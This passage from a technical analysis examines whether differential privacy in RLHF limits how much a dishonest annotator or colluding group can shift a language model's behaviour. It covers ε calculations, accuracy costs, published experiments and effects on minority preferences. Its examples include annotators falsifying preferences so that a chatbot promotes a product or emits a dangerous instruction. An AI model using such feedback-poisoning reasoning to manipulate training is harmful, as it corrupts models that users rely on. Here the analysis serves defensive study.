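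$$\frac{N}{k_1 d\,(2+e^{2B}+e^{-2B})},$$

or about 1,050 in the example. The weights can therefore move by at most 2/1,050, or 0.0019, and no response's score can change by more than that. The lemma then gives ε = 0.038 for one comparison and 3.8 for an annotator.

That would raise the cap to 0.96, but policies of this form also satisfy a stronger bound. An ordinary ε-private rule may let one person multiply the odds of an event by up to $e^{2\varepsilon}$, by raising its probability by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ and lowering the probability of its opposite by the same factor. For these policies, the normalising constant $Z$ cancels from the odds, so one person can multiply them by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The largest possible shift in probability is then $\tanh(\varepsilon/4)$ instead of $\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$.

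| Constant | ε per comparison | ε per annotator | General cap | Cap for this kind of policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.017 | 1.7 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Recalculated | 0.038 | 3.8 | 0.96 | 0.74 |

With both adjustments, the cap is 0.74, close to the 0.69 that the published formula gives. Neither offers much protection.

Most of the weakness comes from fitting the reward by regression. Pai and Roth describe the exponential mechanism that scores outcomes by participants' average utility, and show that it maximises this average plus entropy weighted by 2/(ε$n$). With 1,000 annotators and ε = 0.1, that weight is 0.02, equivalent to the same KL weight with a uniform starting policy. One annotator can change an average over 1,000 people by only 0.001, but can move a score fitted by regression by up to 0.19.

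### When the bound on the reward fails

The example uses favourable values. If the responses differ in some feature in only 1% of comparisons, by a length of 1 each time, the sum for that direction is 1,000 instead of 10,000. Then $k_1$ is at least 10, the published formula gives ε = 17 per annotator, and the cap is practically 1. This problem is likely for subjects that come up in few prompts.

The bound on the weights, $B$, matters even more because it appears inside an exponential. With $B$ = 1, the largest score gap is 2 points, so no response can win more than 88% of comparisons against another. Raising $B$ to 2 allows win rates of up to 98%, but ε per annotator rises to about 11. One-sided comparisons weaken the guarantee because the likelihood is nearly flat for them, so the same push moves the weights further. Large feature vectors also raise ε. At $d$ = 768, the vector length for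 the smallest GPT-2, the published formula gives an ε of about 129 per annotator.

A developer could reduce the dependence on coverage by penalising large weights in the regression. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, discuss how the curvature this adds limits the effect of a single record. A penalty of $500\|\theta\|^2$ has a curvature of 1,000 in every direction, almost as much as the data supply in the favourable case. It would keep ε at or below 4 per annotator however poor the coverage, but would also pull everyone's estimated preferences towards zero.

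None of these calculations applies when developers retrain the whole network. The loss may then have several minima, and changing a few labels could make training converge to a different one.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues also offer an (ε, δ) version for uneven coverage, which lowers the scores of poorly covered responses so that the policy rarely chooses them. Its δ contains a factor equal to the number of possible responses. That may be acceptable for a short list of possible responses, but there are so many possible 100-word texts that the guarantee would usually be meaningless.

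### Privacy over many responses

Suppose one annotator's lie raises the chance that a chatbot recommends a certain product from 50% to 55%. An observer who sees one response can correctly guess whether the annotator lied at most 52.5% of the time. After seeing 1,000 independent responses to the same prompt, the observer can count the recommendations and guess correctly about 94% of the time, because the randomness in individual responses averages out but the change in the policy remains.

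The composition rules from earlier describe the same loss. If one response is 1.7-private for an annotator, two together are 3.4-private and ten are 17-private. Zhang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is weaker than that of methods that make the whole policy private. If a developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can calculate the response probabilities, so the randomness of the responses no longer protects annotators.

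Dwork and Feldman (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Prediction*, draw the same distinction for prediction services, defining privacy for one prediction separately from privacy for an interface that answers a series of questions. The second matters in practice, and they cite attacks in which researchers used only the answers from Amazon's and Google's prediction services to determine whether a particular record was in the training data.

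### Incentives over average utility

The company that sells the product may care only about how often the chatbot recommends it. If each recommendation is worth 1 to the company and any other response 0, the lie raises the company's average utility per response from 0.50 to 0.55. That average gain is 0.05 whether the chatbot gives one response or a billion, and whether or not the developer publishes the weights.

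This holds generally. Let $v_i(x,y)$, between 0 and 1, be the value that annotator $i$ places on response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let utility be the average value over some fixed distribution of prompts:

$$u_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\,v_i(x,y)\Big].$$

If the honest policy is π and a lie would produce π′, then

$$u_i(\pi')-u_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y\big(\pi'(y\mid x)-\pi(y\mid x)\big)v_i(x,y)\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi'(\cdot\mid x),\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]\;\le\;\tanh(\varepsilon/2),$$

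where ε is the annotator's guarantee for a single response. Utility is linear in the response probabilities, so the number of responses never enters. The bound also holds separately for each prompt, which means that an annotator who cares about a single question gains no more than one who cares about them all.

This step is an inference from the one-response lemma. Zhang, Shi and colleagues discuss privacy but do not analyse incentives. The closest published statement is in Feldman and Vondrák, who note that if each prediction is ε-private, changing one record changes the expected loss at any point by at most $e^{\varepsilon}-1$. They use this bound to study how well performance on training data predicts performance on new data. Replacing the loss with 1 minus an annotator's utility gives a bound on the annotator's gain from lying.

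They call this kind of bound uniform stability. A procedure can therefore be approximately strategyproof for average utility without being private, so the goal may require less data. Dwork and Feldman show that in standard regression problems, a private model needs more data as the number of features grows, but a single private prediction need not. Their methods predict numbers, however, and no one has yet shown that RLHF can achieve the same reduction.

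### When utility is not an average

The argument fails if utility depends on a pattern across many responses. Suppose a retailer will stock the product only if the chatbot recommends it at least 525 times in 1,000 trials, and the company cares about nothing else. The lie raises the company's chance of success from about 6% to 95%, although it changes the average response by only 5 percentage points. A utility that rises smoothly with the average is less dangerous, because the gain from lying is at most the utility's steepest slope times the change in the average.

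Someone who needs only one success can also gain a lot from a lie even when the average value of a response barely changes. Suppose an attacker wants the model to reveal a dangerous instruction at least once in a million responses. If the chance per response is one in ten million, this happens about 10% of the time. At ε = 1.7, a lie could multiply the chance per response by up to 5.5 and raise the overall probability to 42%, while changing the average value of a response by less than one in a million.

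Conversations are an intermediate case. If a conversation's value depends on five replies, and each reply depends on the earlier ones, the relevant outcome is the whole conversation. Five replies at ε = 1.7 give a total of 8.5, which makes the general cap 0.9996. Averaging over many such conversations doesn't raise the cap, but the cap for one conversation is already too close to 1 to be useful.

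To limit what annotators with any of these interests can gain, a developer needs a guarantee that covers the whole policy, such as the one from a private reward model. The existing randomness may be enough if annotators care only about averages and ε is small.

### Training and sampling in practice

The lemma describes the exact best policy, which developers can only approximate for long texts. Zhang, Shi and colleagues allow for this error. If the trained policy gives every response a probability within a factor of $e^{\hat\varepsilon}$ of the best policy's, on every dataset, then one response is $(\varepsilon+2\hat\varepsilon)$-private. This condition is hard to check, since one very rare response can violate it. If training makes such a response a thousand times too likely, $\hat\varepsilon$ must be at least 6.9.

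For average utility, a weaker condition suffices. If the trained policy is always within 0.02 of the best one in total variation distance at each prompt, the cap on the gain rises by at most 0.04. Very rare responses then hardly matter. But the condition still has to hold for every dataset a dishonest annotator could have produced, and a developer sees only one of these.

The chatbot must also sample from the policy. Developers sometimes set it to give the most likely response every time. If two responses have probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, a tiny change in the reward can then completely change the output. Drawing several candidates and returning the one with the highest reward causes nearly the same problem. If the starting policy is equally likely to give either of two responses and the developer draws ten candidates, the higher-scoring response appears among them 99.9% of the time,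 so an annotator who reverses a close ranking changes the output almost every time. This method is safe only with a private reward model like that of Cho and Sun.

### The cost of a larger τ

A developer can lower the cap by raising τ. With the recalculated constant and the stronger bound, limiting an annotator's gain to 0.05 in the running example requires raising τ from 0.1 to about 1.9. If the starting policy gives two responses equally often and one leads by 1 point in reward, the trained policy chooses the better one 99.995% of the time at τ = 0.1 but only 63% of the time at τ = 1.9. The larger penalty reduces everyone's influence, including that of 1,000 honest annotators who agree.

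It also leaves more of the outcome to the starting policy, and the cap doesn't limit whoever shaped that.

Some theoretical results make a large τ look less harmful than this. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier analyses required as much data with a KL penalty as without one. Newer results show faster learning with the penalty. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper bound on the shortfall from the best policy that is proportional to 1/τ, so doubling τ halves the bound. But the paper measures the shortfall on an objective that includes the penalty, so a policy gets credit for staying close to its starting point even if annotators would have preferred it to move.

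Wu and colleagues flip labels before training, which protects the whole policy at any τ. At ε = 0.017 per comparison, flipping leaves the 100,000 comparisons with about as much information as 7 unflipped ones. Relying on sampling instead keeps all the information in the labels but provides a much weaker form of privacy.

Recruiting more annotators avoids both drawbacks. The ε for each annotator is proportional to 1/($n$τ), so at τ = 0.1 about 19,000 annotators would lower the cap to 0.05, if coverage stayed as good as in the example.

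## What the cap costs in accuracy

Private training can meet any cap on the gain from lying, but the noise it adds makes the learned reward less accurate. Setting ε = 0.1 caps an annotator's gain at 0.05. In the running example, the best method with a proven error rate should then add about as much error as the annotators' own randomness does. Flipping labels instead would destroy nearly all the information in the data. Most experiments use a much larger ε or protect one comparison at a time, so they provide little evidence of how accurate a model with a useful cap would be.

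### Protecting one label

Theorists measure accuracy by the distance between the true reward weights and the estimated ones. Suppose the feature vectors and the true weight vector have length at most 1, and the comparisons cover every direction about equally. With $N$ comparisons and no privacy, the error is of order $d/\sqrt N$. This sampling error exists because annotators answer partly at random. Ignoring constants, it is 0.032 in the running example. A developer who ignored the data and set every weight to zero would have an error of at most 1, so an estimate with a larger error than that is useless.

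Chowdhury and colleagues work out what privacy for a single label adds to this. If each label is flipped separately, the extra error is of order

$$\frac{d}{(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\sqrt N},$$

and no other way of randomising labels one by one can do much better. At ε = 0.1, this comes to 0.30. A developer who holds the true labels and adds noise once, to the total loss, pays at most about $d\sqrt d/(N\varepsilon)$, or 0.003. The two methods differ because the noise in $N$ separate flips averages out only at the rate $1/\sqrt N$, whereas a single draw of noise has to hide one label's share of the total, which is $1/N$. The matching lower bound is smaller by a factor of $d$, and Chowdhury and colleagues leave that gap as an open question.

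Protecting one label is therefore nearly free for a developer with 100,000 of them, but it hardly limits an annotator who falsifies 100.

### Protecting a whole annotator

Zhang and colleagues prove that no method with annotator-level label privacy can guarantee an error of smaller order than

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{nm}}+\frac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt m\,n\,\varepsilon}.$$

The first term is the sampling error again, since $N=nm$. The second is the error that privacy unavoidably adds. The paper's introduction writes this second term with $\sqrt{mn}$, but its theorem has $\sqrt m\,n$. The introduction's version would make the term 0.1 instead of 0.003 in the running example. The proof in the appendix supports the smaller figure.

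The proof resembles the earlier argument about coalitions. Suppose one of the true weights could take either of two values that differ by Δ. The distributions of one annotator's answers in the two cases differ by at most about $\sqrt m\,\Delta$ in total variation distance. Changing the answers of roughly $\sqrt m\,n\Delta$ annotators is therefore enough to turn typical data from one case into typical data from the other. If that number times ε is well below 1, a private procedure gives nearly the same output in both cases, so it cannot detect differences smaller than about $1/(\sqrt m\,n\varepsilon)$. Errors of this size in each of $d$ weights produce a total distance $\sqrt d$ times as large.

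The table compares this limit with the two methods that Zhang and colleagues analyse, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Source of error | Rate | Running example, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | $d/\sqrt{nm}$ | 0.032 |
| Privacy, lower bound for any method | $\sqrt d/(\sqrt m\,n\varepsilon)$ | 0.003 |
| Privacy, AUP-RLHF | $d\sqrt d/(\sqrt m\,n\varepsilon)$ | 0.032 |
| Privacy, randomised response | $d\sqrt m/(\sqrt n\,\varepsilon)$ | 32 |

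Randomised response is far worse than ignoring the data. Wu and colleagues explain the loss in terms of effective sample size, the number of unflipped comparisons that would carry the same information. For $N$ comparisons with labels flipped at a given ε, this is about $N\tanh^2(\varepsilon/2)$. To protect all 100 labels from one annotator at ε = 0.1, the developer has to flip each at ε = 0.001, which reduces the effective size of the whole dataset to a fortieth of one comparison. The looser setting of ε = 0.0125 for each label, which also caps the gain at 0.05, leaves about four comparisons. Using one comparison from each annotator and discarding the other 99 leaves two or three.

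AUP-RLHF, which removes outlying annotators and then adds less noise, is much more accurate. Its privacy error is still $d$ times the lower bound, a gap that Zhang and colleagues attribute to their assumption about coverage. A more accurate method may exist, or the true lower bound may be higher than the one proven.

### When the AUP-RLHF rate applies

The accuracy theorem for AUP-RLHF covers any ε up to 10, but it also needs enough annotators. The algorithm divides them into groups and trains on one group after another, and each group of size $n_i$ must satisfy

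$$n_i>\frac{\log(mdn_i)\,\log(mdn_i/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $m$ = 100, $d$ = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the theorem requires about 4,100 people in each group. The smallest of the three groups contains an eighth of the annotators, so the theorem applies only when there are at least about 33,000 annotators in total. The running example has 1,000, so the figure of 0.032 is an extrapolation.

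The constants in the bound are also large. When the weights have length at most 1, the bound multiplies both the sampling and privacy errors by about 9.5, because the Bradley–Terry curve is flat where one response is a clear favourite. The privacy error also has a logarithmic factor of about 25. Together, these factors raise the privacy error for 1,000 annotators from 0.032 to 7.6, which is too large to guarantee anything. For 33,000 annotators it is about 0.26. The actual error could be much smaller, since proofs of this kind are usually pessimistic, so the rates are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting a model's error.

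### How many annotators a target needs

For a small cap α, the required ε is about 2α. The privacy error of AUP-RLHF equals the sampling error when

$$n=\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}\approx\frac{d}{4\alpha^2}.$$

The number of comparisons per annotator cancels out. The table also shows the result for 768 features, the number that the smallest GPT-2 supplies.

| Cap on gain, α | ε | Annotators needed, $d$ = 10 | Annotators needed, $d$ = 768 |
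|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 250 | 19,200 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 76,800 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 25,000 | 1,920,000 |

Making the privacy error a tenth of the sampling error takes 100 times as many annotators as making the two equal. A method that achieved the lower bound would need far fewer annotators, about 10 to make the two errors equal when α = 0.05 and $d$ = 10. To hold the privacy error at a fixed size instead, the developer needs a number of annotators proportional to 1/α, so halving the cap doubles the number required.

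Doubling the number of annotators $n$ halves the privacy error, while doubling the number of comparisons per annotator $m$ reduces it by only 29%. With more annotators, each has a smaller share of the average, so hiding one person's contribution takes less noise. Extra comparisons from the same people only make each person's average gradient less variable, which lets AUP-RLHF use a smaller radius.

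A developer can therefore lower the privacy error by spreading the same number of comparisons over more people. The rates below are for 100,000 comparisons at ε = 0.1.

| Annotators | Comparisons each | Sampling error | Privacy error, AUP-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.003 |

Zhang and colleagues' measurements fit this pattern. On a summarisation dataset at ε = 3, the noise in AUP-RLHF rose from 0.14 to 0.46 as comparisons per person increased from 5 to 50. They explain that when the total data is fixed, more comparisons per person means each training step averages over fewer people.

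All of these rates assume that everyone has the same true weights. If annotators have different tastes, their average gradients don't converge however many comparisons they give, so the radius can't shrink. Clipping at a fixed length still works, but its noise doesn't fall as $m$ grows. Removing $\sqrt m$ from the AUP-RLHF rate raises the privacy error in the running example tenfold, to 0.32. Disagreement among annotators is therefore another reason to spend the budget on more people.

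### From reward error to policy error

The formula for the best policy shows how much a wrong reward costs. As the earlier proof found, a policy π falls short of the best policy π* by exactly $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ on the penalised objective. Suppose the estimated weights are off by a distance $e$. No response's score is then wrong by more than $e$, and the two policies differ only through a factor of $e^{\pm e/\tau}$ and a normalising constant. The divergence between two such policies is at most $e^2/2\tau^2$, so

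$$\text{shortfall}\;\le\;\frac{e^2}{2\tau}.$$

At τ = 0.1, an error of 0.032 lowers the reward by at most 0.005 points, when two responses can differ by up to 2 points. An error of 0.32, as with fixed clipping, could lower it by 0.5 points. Because the loss in reward depends on the square of the error, the part due to privacy falls as $1/n^2$, where $n$ is the number of annotators. Ten times as many annotators would therefore cut that part by a factor of 100.

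Cho and Sun prove a bound of this form for a private reward model trained on $N$ comparisons:

$$\text{shortfall}\;\lesssim\;\frac1\tau\Big(\frac dN+\frac{d}{N^2\varepsilon^2}\Big).$$

They also show that, for ε up to 1 and a fixed τ, no private method can improve on these two rates by more than logarithmic factors once $N$ exceeds a multiple of $d/\varepsilon$. With fewer comparisons, their upper and lower bounds no longer match. The privacy term is the smaller of the two when $N$ is above $1/\varepsilon^2$, which is only 100 comparisons at ε = 0.1. This threshold lacks the factor of $d$ in the earlier calculation because they assume coverage stays constant as features are added. It also counts comparisons instead of people, so it applies to protecting one answer. Protecting an annotator takes much more data.

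When each label is flipped separately, Wu and colleagues find that the shortfall is of order $1/\big((e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2N\big)$ and prove a matching lower bound. Privacy multiplies the sampling error instead of adding to it, so more data reduces the shortfall but never makes the effect of privacy minor by comparison. They also prove that a developer who keeps collecting comparisons during training can hold the total shortfall over $T$ rounds to the order of $\log T/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2$, though they describe their algorithm as computationally intractable.

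These fast rates hold only if the KL penalty counts as part of the goal. A developer who cares only about the reward, and always picks the response with the highest estimated score, can lose up to $2e$. When the error $e$ is 0.032, the loss can reach 0.06 points, twelve times the shortfall when the penalty is counted.

The loss can be much smaller when the best response is well ahead of the others, because an imprecise reward model may still rank it first. *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen and Tan, 2024) shows that, for a short list of prompts and responses, the average loss from choosing the wrong response falls exponentially, as $e^{-cN/H}$ for some constant $c$. The hardness $H$ depends on the gap in quality between each response and the best one, and is larger when the gaps are small. Adding label privacy leaves $H$ unchanged for very large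 $N$, because the variance of the privacy noise falls as $1/N^2$, faster than the $1/N$ of the sampling noise. The result covers privacy only for single labels, but the same comparison of rates suggests that a developer with enough annotators could identify clearly better responses with little loss of accuracy, even with a small ε for each person.

### Experiments that protect annotators

Zhang and colleagues ran the closest test of what an incentive guarantee requires, because they protected all of each person's labels. In one task, language models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Each of 2,500 annotators provided 10 comparisons, and a separate sentiment classifier scored the results. At equal distances from the starting policy, policies trained with AUP-RLHF scored higher than those trained with three other annotator-level methods.

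The other task was summarising Reddit posts, with 1,800 annotators and 50 comparisons per annotator. GPT-4 judged each summary against one from the starting model. At ε = 3, every private method won less than half the time, so training on the private feedback had made the summaries worse. With Gemma-2-2B, AUP-RLHF won 39% of the time at ε = 3 and 63% at ε = 8.

Neither value of ε meaningfully limits what an annotator could gain by lying, and the feedback improved the summaries only at the larger one. One annotator among 1,800 probably had too little influence to gain much, but that would be because of the size of the group, and the privacy guarantee doesn't prove it.

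AUP-RLHF may also lose its advantage at the values of ε that matter for incentives. With 50 comparisons per person, Zhang and colleagues measured these noise levels:

| ε | AUP-RLHF | Clipping at a fixed length |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 2.43 | 2.40 |

At ε = 1 the two methods need the same amount of noise. If the trend continues, simple clipping would need less noise at ε = 0.1.

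### Experiments that protect single comparisons

Cho and Sun trained a reward model on 32,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset about helpful and harmless answers. They kept the language model Gemma-2B-IT fixed and learned only a linear reward on its features. On 8,000 held-out comparisons, the reward model scored the annotator's preferred response higher 58.9% of the time at ε = 0.5, 59.4% at ε = 1 and 59.7% at ε = 2. Guessing would achieve 50%. Since accuracy hardly changes with ε, Cho and Sun think the fixed features limit accuracy more than the noise does.

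Two methods that train the policy itself with privacy scored only 52% to 53%, but the comparison is imperfect because Cho and Sun judged those methods by which response the policy gave a higher probability. They could compare all the policies directly in a simulation with known rewards, 1,000 comparisons, ε = 1 and τ = 2. The policy from the private reward model fell short of the best policy by 43% of the starting policy's shortfall. Private DPO's shortfall was 480% of the starting policy's, so private training had made the policy much worse. The private reward model's advantage depended on having enough data and a strong penalty. Private DPO did better with τ = 0.5 and only 100 comparisons.

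If every comparison in HH-RLHF came from a different person, ε = 0.5 would cap each person's gain at 0.24. If 320 people had given 100 comparisons each, the guarantee for each person would be ε = 50, which is too weak to meaningfully limit anyone's gain. To protect each of those 320 people at ε = 0.1, the developer would have to add roughly 500 times as much noise to each training step.

Wu and colleagues tested smaller values of ε. They flipped the labels of 38,821 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and trained Llama-3.2-1B on the result. The starting model had a win rate of 53.8% on the test comparisons, and ordinary DPO without privacy reached 70.4%. With privacy, the win rate was 53.0% at ε = 0.1, 55.4% at ε = 0.5 and 60.7% at ε = 2. With 2,313 test comparisons, chance could easily move each figure by a percentage point, so the only private model clearly better than the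 starting model is the one trained at ε = 2.

The effective sample size explains these results. Flipping labels reduced the 38,821 comparisons to the equivalent of about 97 at ε = 0.1, 2,300 at ε = 0.5 and 22,500 at ε = 2. A developer who held the true labels and added noise during training would lose much less, so the experiment doesn't show that every method would fail at ε = 0.1.

The next table gives the caps for all three sets of experiments. The last column uses the exact composition formula for an annotator with 100 flipped labels.

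| Experiment | Unit protected | ε | Result | Cap for that unit | Cap for an annotator with 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, summaries | Annotator | 3 | 39% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| | | 8 | 63% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Cho and Sun | Full record | 0.5 | 58.9% | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| | | 1 | 59.4% | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| | | 2 | 59.7% | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Wu and colleagues | Label | 0.1 | 53.0% | 0.05 | 0.38 |
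| | | 0.5 | 55.4% | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| | | 2 | 60.7% | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The percentages measure different things, so they can be compared only within each experiment. The only cap of 0.05 applies to a single label, and training produced no visible improvement in that run. No experiment had both a cap that small for a whole annotator and a model that learned something from the feedback.

These researchers chose ε to limit what an outsider could learn about annotators, and none of them tried to test incentives. An ε that seems acceptable for privacy can still be much too large to discourage lying.

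### Larger models

The largest test so far, by Jiang and colleagues in August 2026, used Llama, Pythia and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They report that PrivDPO outperformed other private methods on three benchmarks, and that a 32-billion-parameter model could learn from private preferences without a notable loss of quality. This is good evidence that model size need not be an obstacle to label privacy. But PrivDPO protects one preference at a time, so at the same ε, the cap on an annotator with 100 comparisons would be as weak as in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

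Extending this to whole annotators would be difficult in practice. The gradient from a single comparison can take up more than 100 gigabytes in a model of that size, and large training systems split gradients across many processors without ever assembling one comparison's gradient in full. PrivDPO avoids this problem by multiplying each comparison's loss by a random number. Annotator-level clipping would have the same problem because it requires computing the length of each person's average gradient. Cho and Sun train only a linear reward on fixed features, which keeps the gradients small enough to clip but makes the reward model less flexible.

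Some newer work does define privacy for everything a person submits. *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (2026) has people rank several responses to each prompt, and its strongest definition covers all of one person's rankings together. The paper notes that the noise generally has to suit the whole set of rankings instead of each one separately. But the definition requires randomising each person's data before the developer sees it, so annotators could tamper with the randomisation, as they could when flipping labels on their own devices.

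## What the cap does to minority preferences

The cap on coalitions also limits people who honestly agree with one another. If $g$ people change their reports, ε-differential privacy lets the probability of any outcome shift by at most

$$\frac{e^{g\varepsilon}-1}{e^{g\varepsilon}+1}=\tanh(g\varepsilon/2).$$

At ε = 0.01, the formula limits 20 colluders to a shift of 0.10. The same limit applies to the 20 annotators in the running example who share a strong preference, because the formula does not include motive. A developer therefore cannot choose an ε that restricts the colluders without restricting these annotators equally.

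### How large a group has to be

Suppose the 20 are low-income students who want the college-admissions chatbot to mention the Pell Grant. If they had answered like everyone else, the developer would have released a policy that mentions the grant with probability 5%. Their honest answers can multiply that probability by at most $e^{20\varepsilon}$, raising it to at most 6.1% at ε = 0.01 and 37% at ε = 0.1.

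To raise the probability of an outcome from 5% to 95%, a group of $g$ people must also cut the probability of the opposite outcome from 95% to 5%, a factor of 19. This requires $e^{g\varepsilon}\ge 19$, so the group needs at least $\ln 19/\varepsilon$ members, or roughly $3/\varepsilon$. That is 30 people at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 295 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

| People in the group | Largest shift at ε = 0.01 | Largest shift at ε = 0.1 |
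|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.9999 |
| 300 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The total number of annotators does not appear in the formula. The 20 students are 2% of 1,000 annotators. If the developer recruited 100,000 people and the share of low-income students stayed at 2%, the group would have 2,000 members, and neither value of ε would meaningfully limit them. A group of 20 that made up two thirds of a panel of 30 would still face the limit of 0.10 at ε = 0.01.

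A group large enough to escape this limit may still have little effect on the model. Averaging can dilute its preferences even without differential privacy, noise can obscure them, and clipping can reduce their influence.

### Averaging

Suppose 980 annotators have a 0.1-point preference for an answer that leaves out the grant, and the 20 students have a 10-point preference for the answer that mentions it. The average preference favours mentioning the grant by 0.10 points. But the 980 choose the answer that mentions it 47.5% of the time and the 20 choose it almost always, so it wins 48.6% of all comparisons and ordinary regression puts it 0.06 points behind. If the students cared a thousand times as much, the estimate would be practically the same, because they already choose that answer almost every time.

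Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count is the average, over annotators, of its percentile in each person's ranking. A response that could decide whether someone goes to college can rank no higher than first for that person. When utilities roughly follow a bell curve, the percentile changes little with utility at either extreme, so very strong likes and dislikes count for less than they would in an average of utilities.

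The two methods rank responses in the same order if people's disagreements follow the same random pattern for every response. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition, since opinions about the grant differ far more than opinions about, say, how to format an essay. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average utility from pooled comparisons in which people simply pick what they prefer. If the 20 students had cared only slightly about the grant, they would have made the same choices, but the right decision would have been to leave it out.

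A developer who knows which answers came from which person can learn a little more, because people with strong preferences answer more consistently. But anyone can fake consistency, as Ada could have done. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

### Noise

To see what noise does on its own, suppose the developer avoids the averaging problem by asking everyone to rate two finished policies from 0 to 1. Each of the 20 students rates the policy that mentions the grant higher by 1, and each of the other 980 people rates it lower by 0.01. The grant policy's total is higher by 10.2, so without privacy the developer would release it. With the exponential mechanism, the chance of releasing it is 62% at ε = 0.1 and 51% at ε = 0.01.

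With 100,000 annotators in the same proportions, the lead is 1,020, and the grant policy wins 99.4% of the time even at ε = 0.01. The noise is equally likely to shift the result toward either policy. It does the most harm to preferences that have a small total lead, as those of small groups usually do.

### Clipping and outlier removal

Clipping, by contrast, biases the model towards the majority. As training fits the majority's preferences, the gradients of typical annotators shrink towards zero, while those of annotators who disagree stay long. A fixed limit on gradient length then shortens only the gradients of those who disagree.

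In the earlier regression, if the feature difference between the two answers has length 1, the 20 students' average gradients have a length of about 0.52. If the developer clips at 0.1, and random variation in individual answers cancels out, the estimated lead of the grant answer is −0.092. It would be −0.1 without the students and −0.058 without clipping, so clipping removes about four fifths of the students' effect. Clipping at 1 would leave everyone's gradient intact but require ten times as much noise.

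Some methods lower the limit during training, which can make this worse. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn et al., 2025) gives an example in which 60% of data points lie near 0 and 40% near 1, so the mean is 0.4. As the estimate approaches 0, the majority's gradients become tiny and the method lowers the limit to match. Eventually each point can only move the estimate by the same small amount. Since more points push it down than up, the estimate ends at 0.

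Outlier removal can remove a small group's influence entirely. AUP-RLHF, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, drops annotators whose gradients are far from most of their batch. A batch of 50 would contain about one of the 20 students. If that student's gradient is far from the rest, the algorithm always drops the student, and the batch still passes the agreement test because the other 49 gradients are close together.

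This depends on the radius beyond which a gradient counts as far away. In the running example, the radius in Zhang and colleagues' accuracy theorem is roughly 19. Two annotators' gradients can differ by at most 4, so that radius would exclude nobody, but it would also require more noise than ordinary clipping. The method adds less noise than clipping only with a much smaller radius, which can exclude people. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues measured average reward and overall win rates, which would hardly change if 2% of annotators lost their influence.

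Some researchers reduce minority influence on purpose. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) trains image generators with a method meant to reduce the "negative impact of minority samples" and make better use of reliable majority annotations. The method identifies minority samples partly by how much annotators disagree. This may help when the unusual labels are mistakes, but it may also reduce the influence of people who sincerely disagree with the majority.

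### The first evidence of unequal losses

Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested this on a standard set of handwritten digits. They cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500, left about 6,000 of each of the other digits, and trained the same network with and without differential privacy.

| Training method | Accuracy on the digit 8 |
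|---|---|
| No clipping or noise | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Both, at ε = 6.23 | 77% |

Accuracy on the digit 2, which had its full set of images, fell only from 99% to 98%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that the rare digit's gradients would be large enough to overcome the noise if clipping did not shrink them. With only 50 images of the 8, the network could not learn it privately at any ε below 10. The researchers found similar accuracy gaps for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English.

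The small-group limit cannot explain these losses. For 500 images at ε = 6.23, $g\varepsilon$ is above 3,000, so the limit is effectively 1. Zhao and colleagues also note that the group bounds are too weak to explain the gaps that experiments find. The losses came from how the algorithm clips and adds noise, so a better algorithm might avoid them, but the limit of 0.10 on 20 people at ε = 0.01 applies to any algorithm.

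### Why rare cases need memorisation

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why some loss is unavoidable. Many datasets have a long tail, with a few common kinds of example and a great many rare ones. A learner may see only one example of a rare kind, and can't tell whether it is a one-off or represents a small but real share of future cases. The most accurate learner therefore memorises all such examples.

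Feldman measures memorisation by how much an example's presence in the training data raises the chance that the model labels it correctly:

$$\Pr[\text{correct with the example}]-\Pr[\text{correct without it}].$$

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of any event. Including an example in the training data can therefore raise the model's chance of getting that example right by at most $\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$, which is also the cap on an annotator's gain from lying. At ε = 0.1, the cap is about 0.05.

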